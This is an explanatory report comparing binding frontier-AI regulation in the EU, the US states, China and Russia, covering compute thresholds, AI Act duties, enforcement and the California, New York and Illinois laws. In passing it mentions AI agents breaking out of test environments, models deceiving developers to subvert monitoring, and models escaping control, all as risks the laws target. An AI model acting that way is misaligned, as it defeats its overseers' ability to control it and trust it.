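# Who will lead binding AI regulation: the European Union, the United States, China or Russia

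## What binding AI rules are and what it means to lead

Binding AI rules are rules about artificial intelligence that a court or a public authority can enforce with penalties. Company pledges, government guidelines and recommended standards are not binding, even when companies follow them. Most of the binding rules for the most capable AI systems are recent. China's measures on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, took effect in August 2023. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. California enacted a law on the largest developers in September 2025, and Russia's president signed a law on large AI models in July 2026. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the American rules that bind developers come from the states.

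These laws overlap. A company may train a model in San Francisco and sell access to it in Paris while competing with a rival in Hangzhou that answers to different authorities, so it matters whose rules shape what developers do. Some governments have treated this as a contest. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports a widespread view that the AI Act was partly an attempt by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to become the world's leading AI regulator.

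### Kinds of rule

A legislature passes a statute, and as a rule only a legislature can change it. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU statute that applies directly in every member state without national laws to carry it out. Russia's Federal Law 243-FZ is also a statute, but it is a framework law that leaves most of the detail to later government decisions. It has just 13 articles, as Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. It does not set penalties, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), so for now it is formally binding but less so in practice.

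Ministries and regulators issue administrative measures under powers they already hold. The main example is China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which rest on older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Administrative measures are attractive because they can be issued quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, published a draft in April 2023 and a final version, with several requirements relaxed, on 13 July. The measures applied from 15 August, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2023). By comparison, the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

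An American executive order directs federal agencies, so it does less than rules that bind companies. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order put no duty on any developer.

A mandatory standard is a technical specification with legal force. China has one for labels on AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, which specifies what the labels must look like and where they must appear. European AI standards are voluntary. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, but it may show compliance by other means. The standards matter enough that their slow drafting was a main reason for the proposal to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

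Companies face no penalty for declining to join a voluntary code. The best-known example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences, however. The AI Act's article on fines, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under such a code into account when it sets a fine. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) goes further. It requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit severe risks, and makes it a violation of the law to break their own framework. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI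 laws.

Treaties bind states. The leading example for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which has been open for signature since September 2024. It applies to companies only through the laws or other measures that ratifying states adopt to carry it out.

### How laws decide who is covered

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition is awkward to use in law because it is relative. A model at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary by 2026, but a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Most legislators have therefore looked for a quantity they can measure.

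Laws that regulate powerful AI models usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally meant a more capable model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law treats a model as powerful enough to regulate. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers know the parameter and token counts before training starts.

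The EU and California use such thresholds in different ways. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the AI Act's strictest category for models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in that category on other grounds, and change the threshold itself. California defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model, and includes only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A state department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition, but the Legislature has to make the change. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to have high impact capabilities in the EU but would not be covered by California's frontier law.

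Both figures are policy choices. Chun and colleagues recount that the EU's 10²⁵ was reportedly a midpoint between factions that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. A model's total also depends on which computing is counted. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, which means adapting it with further training after its main run. SB 53 counts computing for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes.

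A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including ones that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many will do so. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

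A leading developer has now provided evidence of the second problem. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that relying on that threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If McCandlish is right, most of the models Anthropic released that year fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

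Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic disclosed four days later. His concern about smaller firms is more serious, because a lower threshold would cover more of them unless coverage also depended on company size.

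Other measures of capability also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but finds drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

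Revenue thresholds base a company's duties on its size. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators started at $100 million and raised the figure to meet objections. Revenue thresholds are easy to check and spare start-ups, but they reflect what a company can afford rather than how dangerous its model is. Legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

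China's Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio, video and other content for the public within mainland China, according to Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They therefore cover a small public chatbot but not a far more powerful model that never leaves the laboratory. Russia sets its threshold at one billion parameters, a size that an ordinary laptop can run, so the threshold does not single out frontier models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that only developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of domestic system, must secure their models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation. But anyone who provides a large model must tell users who owns the rights to what it generates and on what terms they may use it.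 Websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let them label AI-generated content.

### Three meanings of "lead"

People who argue about which government leads on AI regulation are often arguing about different things.

People sometimes use "leading" to mean being first to legislate. This is the easiest claim to check, but the answer depends on which laws one counts. China had binding rules for generative AI a year before the EU's AI Act came into force, but the AI Act was the first attempt by a major jurisdiction to cover AI across the whole economy in one statute. An early law gives other governments a text to work from, though it may also lock in a numerical threshold that becomes outdated.

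Leading can also mean imposing the rules that most constrain frontier developers in practice. A rule constrains a developer if it makes the company do something it otherwise would not, such as run an extra test, delay a release or hand documents to a regulator. The maximum fine and the length of the statute are poor guides to how much a rule constrains developers. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires what companies already do changes little at first, but it makes it harder for them to stop.

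In the remaining sense of the word, a jurisdiction leads when other governments borrow its definitions, thresholds or methods. It can lead this way even if its own regulators never punish anyone and it has no frontier developers on its territory.

The EU legislated before California, but California could penalize model developers first. The AI Act had been in force for more than a year when California enacted SB 53, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. However, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines under those duties until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. California's attorney general could seek penalties from 1 January 2026, seven months earlier. It is less clear whether California constrained developers more during those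 months. Its penalties stop at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and the EU's voluntary code was already guiding the developers that had signed it.

### How a rule travels

Market access is the route most often associated with the EU. A government sets conditions for selling in its territory, and foreign companies comply or stay out. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the EU's powers over general-purpose models apply wherever a developer has its headquarters and include restricting a model's access to the market. If a company finds it simpler to offer one product everywhere, it ends up following the same rule in other countries, which is part of what scholars call the Brussels effect.

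A government controls companies at home through the people, offices and assets within its reach. This control can extend to models that nobody outside the company has used. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

A government can lead when others copy its rules, even if it has no power over the company. New York rewrote its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, to match California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's example made New York's law milder, so copying a rule does not always make regulation stricter.

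An international agreement would bind several governments to common rules, but they would first have to want such rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds that governments disagree about whether global harmonisation is desirable and on what terms.

### The four jurisdictions in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | In force | Who is covered | Enforcing authority | Heaviest penalty under the model or service rules |
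|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (statute) | August 2024; model duties from August 2025, fines for model providers from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States | State statutes, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California: January 2026; New York: January 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorneys general | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $3 million for a repeat violation |
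| China | Interim Measures on generative AI (administrative measures) | August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | CAC, with other departments | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| Russia | Federal Law 243-FZ (framework statute) | September 2026; developer duties from March 2027 | Providers of large models (at least one billion parameters) and large websites; security and documentation duties only for developers of sovereign and national models | Ministry of Digital Development, under a draft government resolution | None in the law itself |

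## Why the European Union might lead

The European Union might lead because of its law and its market. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU has a statute that covers AI across the whole economy and also puts specific duties on the developers of the most capable models. Those developers want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people, and they must follow the statute, the AI Act, to do so. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, claims that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator" when the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules began in August 2026.

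Opponents of the Act describe its reach in much the same way. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for a Washington think tank, objects that the law binds providers anywhere in the world whose models reach users in the EU. American firms are the leading suppliers, so they bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The same reach also gives the EU leverage over those firms.

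### How the EU made the law and who runs it

The Commission drafts EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers then amend the draft, and both must approve it. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its rules on how risky a use of AI was and had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December, according to European Sources Online. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the rules that matter most to frontier developers, among the changes that Parliament and the Council later made.

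The Commission alone supervises and enforces that chapter, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. It gives the work to its AI Office. A developer of general-purpose models therefore cannot choose its supervisor by choosing where to open an office. Under the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead, which left Ireland's regulator responsible for many of the largest American technology firms.

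Several bodies advise the AI Office but cannot impose fines. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps them apply the Act consistently. The Scientific Panel's experts must be independent of every AI provider. The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose systemic risks, and it helps develop methods for testing models, according to AGORA's *EU AI Act*. An Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society groups. It met for the second time on 16 November 2026, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

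Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. For high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam marking and hiring, it requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, though the EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and developers must make AI-generated content detectable. The Act imposes no duties on other systems. When preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that these would make up 85% of all AI systems, according to its answers to common questions.

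### Duties of every model provider

The Act regulates models separately from those tiers. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and form part of many different products. Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the basic duties also apply to models well below the frontier.

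The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four of them:

1. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and must give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, in enough detail for those companies to meet their own duties.
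3. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have opted out of having their work mined for data.
4. It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

These are mostly duties to disclose, and none of them limits what a model may be able to do. Providers of open-source models, which anyone may download, modify and share, are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The companies protected by the duty to inform other companies can help enforce it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which a business that builds on a model may complain if it thinks the provider has broken the rules.

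A provider comes under the Act when it places a model on the EU market, whether paid or free and wherever the company is based. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point, or systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Models used only inside a company are harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines extend to models in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The Act is less clear than California's SB 53 about a model that a laboratory uses only to speed up its own research.

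The guidelines are also fairly lenient towards companies that adapt someone else's model, which take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. A start-up that fine-tunes a model for customer service, for example, would normally not have to document how the original developer trained it. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

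### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, which the Act requires when the number no longer reflects the state of the art.

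A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will, whichever is earlier, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training will take about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly five times the threshold. The company knows this before training begins, so it can't wait until launch to notify the Commission.

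The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must present evidence that its model is an exception and that its specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. It might argue, for example, that an inefficient training run left the model well behind the frontier. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

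The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In its answers about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive. A developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

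The Commission's power to designate models will matter more if algorithms keep improving, because a dangerous model could eventually be trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission could then designate that model, whereas California would need a new law to cover it.

*Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four further duties on providers of models in this category. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks, since anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards.

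A serious incident is a malfunction or other failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A near miss, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment without harming anyone, might not count, even though safety researchers would want to hear about it.

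These articles don't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The developer runs the tests, judges the risks and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Much depends on what counts as "state of the art" or an "adequate" level of security, which the statute doesn't specify.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives the details of those terms. Independent experts drafted it through a process with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes three chapters. Two are for all providers: the transparency chapter, which supplies a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter, which explains how to write and apply a copyright policy. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies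 whose models pose systemic risk.

The safety chapter deals with frontier models. It commits a developer to write a safety framework and follow it for each model by identifying the systemic risks, analysing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable before going ahead. Four kinds of risk always need this treatment: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The developer reports its findings to the AI Office when it releases the model. Under the chapter, "without undue delay" means that the first report of a serious incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

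A company can demonstrate that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other companies get. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently, so they learn early how the regulator interprets it. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must use other adequate means to show that it meets them, and the Commission assesses those means.

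This protection is limited because the Code does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a European standard, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law. The European Parliament notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models. But a regulator would struggle to punish a company for following an officially endorsed code, so the Code probably serves as the rulebook in practice for now.

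### The Commission's powers and the fines

The Commission can now demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it, in addition to ordering corrections and imposing fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

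The Commission can require a developer to mitigate a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has produced a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. Its separate power to order compliance covers the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53 and the duties on authorised representatives in Article 54, but the text doesn't mention the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. The Commission can still fine a developer for breaking those duties, but to order a specific safeguard, it needs people who can test a frontier model well enough to substantiate the concern.

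Fines are capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the flat amount matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's response to preliminary findings. A developer can also be fined for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. According to the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

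The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic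 about safety incidents.

### Why the EU wanted these rules

The EU's first motive is to protect its single market. If each of the 27 member states wrote its own AI law, a company would face 27 sets of rules, and the EU exists in large part to prevent that. The Act's opening article gives improving the single market as its purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites the treaty provision that the EU uses to harmonise national laws for the single market. Protecting that market gives the EU a reason to legislate before national laws diverge, even while the technology is still changing.

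The other stated reason is to protect fundamental rights. The Act is meant to protect health, safety, democracy and the rights in the EU's Charter, so many of its bans concern surveillance and discrimination. The Commission also argues that people and public bodies will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. That claim is plausible but hard to test, and the Commission, as a regulator, has an interest in making it.

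Europe's small share of frontier development gives it another incentive to regulate, though officials are less likely to mention it. Strict rules are easier to pass politically when most of the companies that bear the cost are American. Events during the negotiations fit this explanation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and even these two young developers were enough to produce resistance from large member states. But European businesses also depend on foreign models, so the EU could suffer if its rules drive suppliers away.

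### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the theory in a 2020 book. Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the rest of the world without any treaty if it meets five conditions:

1. It has a large market that foreign companies do not want to leave.
2. It has the regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and legal powers, to write rules and enforce them.
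3. It chooses strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the weaker ones too.
4. It regulates something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, while investors can take their capital elsewhere.
5. The company's product or conduct is hard to divide by market, so it is cheaper or simpler to follow one standard everywhere.

When companies apply EU rules outside the EU for these reasons, scholars call it a *de facto* Brussels effect. A *de jure* effect occurs when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The first can lead to the second, since a company that already follows EU rules in its home country has little reason to oppose a similar law there and may want its local competitors to face the same costs. But governments can also copy an EU law when no company has changed its behaviour.

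In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to AI two years before the Act became law. They forecast that both effects were likely for parts of the EU's rules, and that the EU's influence would be more significant than that of the United States or China. Their main precedent was the GDPR, which led companies to change products in several countries outside the EU and influenced other governments' laws. In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel had called for an AI equivalent of the GDPR.

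Their forecast was based on a draft that did not yet include the final chapter on general-purpose models. They also considered changes to liability law, which have only partly happened. The EU updated its product liability rules in 2024, but the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. Their prediction therefore can't simply be applied to frontier models, although the conditions behind it can.

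Frontier AI easily meets some of Bradford's conditions. The European market is large, and the Act's rules are stricter than California's, at least in their penalties. The Act also applies according to where a product is offered, so a developer can't avoid it by training its models in Texas or moving its headquarters, although it can keep a product out of Europe. Regulatory capacity is less certain, because it takes more than legal powers, and the AI Office has had those for only four months.

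Whether companies can offer a separate version of their product in Europe depends on the duty. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies would train a separate one for Europe. Duties that affect how a developer selects training data, tests a model or secures its parameters will therefore tend to shape the version that everyone uses. Once a developer publishes a summary of its training content, readers outside Europe can see it too. Companies can, however, switch labels, notices and content filters on or off according to a user's location. The theory therefore predicts a strong effect for duties that apply during development and a weak one for those that apply only when someone uses the product.

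Even then, EU law may not be the cause of a worldwide safety practice. Large developers were publishing safety frameworks before any statute required it. Crediting the EU would require evidence that a company added a test or changed a release because of the AI Act.

### Can Europe write good rules for an industry it mostly lacks?

American critics often contrast the EU's rules with its lack of leading AI companies, as Bolt (2026) does in the title of *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry — but Plenty of New AI Rules*. The contrast raises a serious objection, though it proves little by itself. Officials far from the laboratories may not know which tests are informative or which safeguards are practical. Their voters would also lose less than Californians if a badly written rule held the industry back.

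The first part of the objection is weaker than it sounds, because governments routinely regulate imported medicines, cars and aircraft, even when their own countries make none. They require evidence from the manufacturer and hire people who can assess it. The AI Act does the same through documentation duties, access to models and a panel of outside scientists. It also leaves technical detail to the Code, which frontier developers could help to shape and which experts can revise without a new statute.

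Europe's distance from the AI industry did not stop it from choosing a compute threshold that a leading developer later endorsed. Negotiators reportedly reached the figure as a compromise, and Anthropic now recommends the same one for large developers. The threshold is a useful test case because outsiders seem likely to get such a number wrong. However, the negotiators may just have been lucky, and other developers may disagree with Anthropic.

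Delays to the standards for high-risk systems are better evidence for the objection. European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Because these standards concern products such as hiring software, the delays don't show that Europe will fail with frontier models, but they do show that the EU can pass a law well before it has worked out the technical details.

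A shortage of local expertise is likely to cause more trouble when the AI Office checks compliance than when people draft a code, because they can consult developers and compare their advice. An official reading one company's safety report on a model has to notice what the report omits, and most people with recent experience of training such models work for the companies the office supervises.

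## Why the United States might lead

The case for American leadership starts with the fact that most leading AI developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, so Californian and federal authorities can reach their staff, records and assets directly. A government that can compel a developer at home can shape a model before anyone in any country buys access to it, without waiting for the product to reach its own market.

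So far the states have used this power more than Washington has. California enacted SB 53, and about two weeks later the law firm Latham & Watkins published a client note titled *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model.

### The argument from home jurisdiction

A developer's home jurisdiction is the country where it has its headquarters, staff and assets. Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a powerful model and, instead of selling it, uses it for three months to write code and run experiments. The AI Act may not apply yet, because the company has not placed the model on the EU market.

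California's SB 53 already applies to sufficiently large companies with sufficiently large AI models. A company's safety framework must explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send summaries of any assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A safety employee who thinks managers are hiding a danger can report it to the state's attorney general.

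A government can also enforce rules more easily against companies based in its own country. American courts can order witnesses to testify and can collect a penalty from a company's assets. A foreign regulator may have a legal right to a company's documents, but if the company refuses to hand them over, the regulator's strongest remedy is to ban the product, which also hurts the businesses and consumers who use it.

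As with the Brussels effect, a test that California prompts a company to run also affects the model that people use in Berlin or Jakarta. But a company's home government can intervene earlier in a model's development than a foreign one can.

The United States has the most power over these companies, but it may choose not to use that power because it also gains the most from their success. American officials also have no direct authority over developers in China, though they can restrict the chips those developers buy.

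### What the three state laws share

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and, in March 2026, an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

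The three laws cover the same models and companies because New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions. These set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so some duties can begin before the model is finished.

New York's legislators copied some of California's findings as well as its definitions. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) opens with a finding that California leads the world in AI innovation, and lists wildfire forecasting among the technology's benefits. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January makes the same claim for New York and also lists wildfire forecasting.

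All three laws aim at catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
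- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the model's parameters) from theft. The company must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

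Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the definition depends on harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. But developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state laws therefore cover some near misses that would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

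| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
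| Filing with the state before operating | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What each state added

California supplied the template and the strongest whistleblower protection. Its law bars frontier developers from punishing a safety employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share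 the reports with their directors every quarter.

However, California's specific protections cover only the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across the same danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

New York shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. New York also created a specialised office that can write regulations and consider requiring further disclosures, so the rules can change without a new statute.

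A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with this office that names its major owners and contacts. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the bill sets no safety standard that a company must meet before filing. The civil penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a large developer.

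New York's lawmakers also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts of the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the final law as requiring developers to audit their safety protocols, but the amending bill contains no such duty.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines New York's deadline, filing requirement and fines with most of California's whistleblower rules, but leaves out California's rule on the burden of proof. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification.

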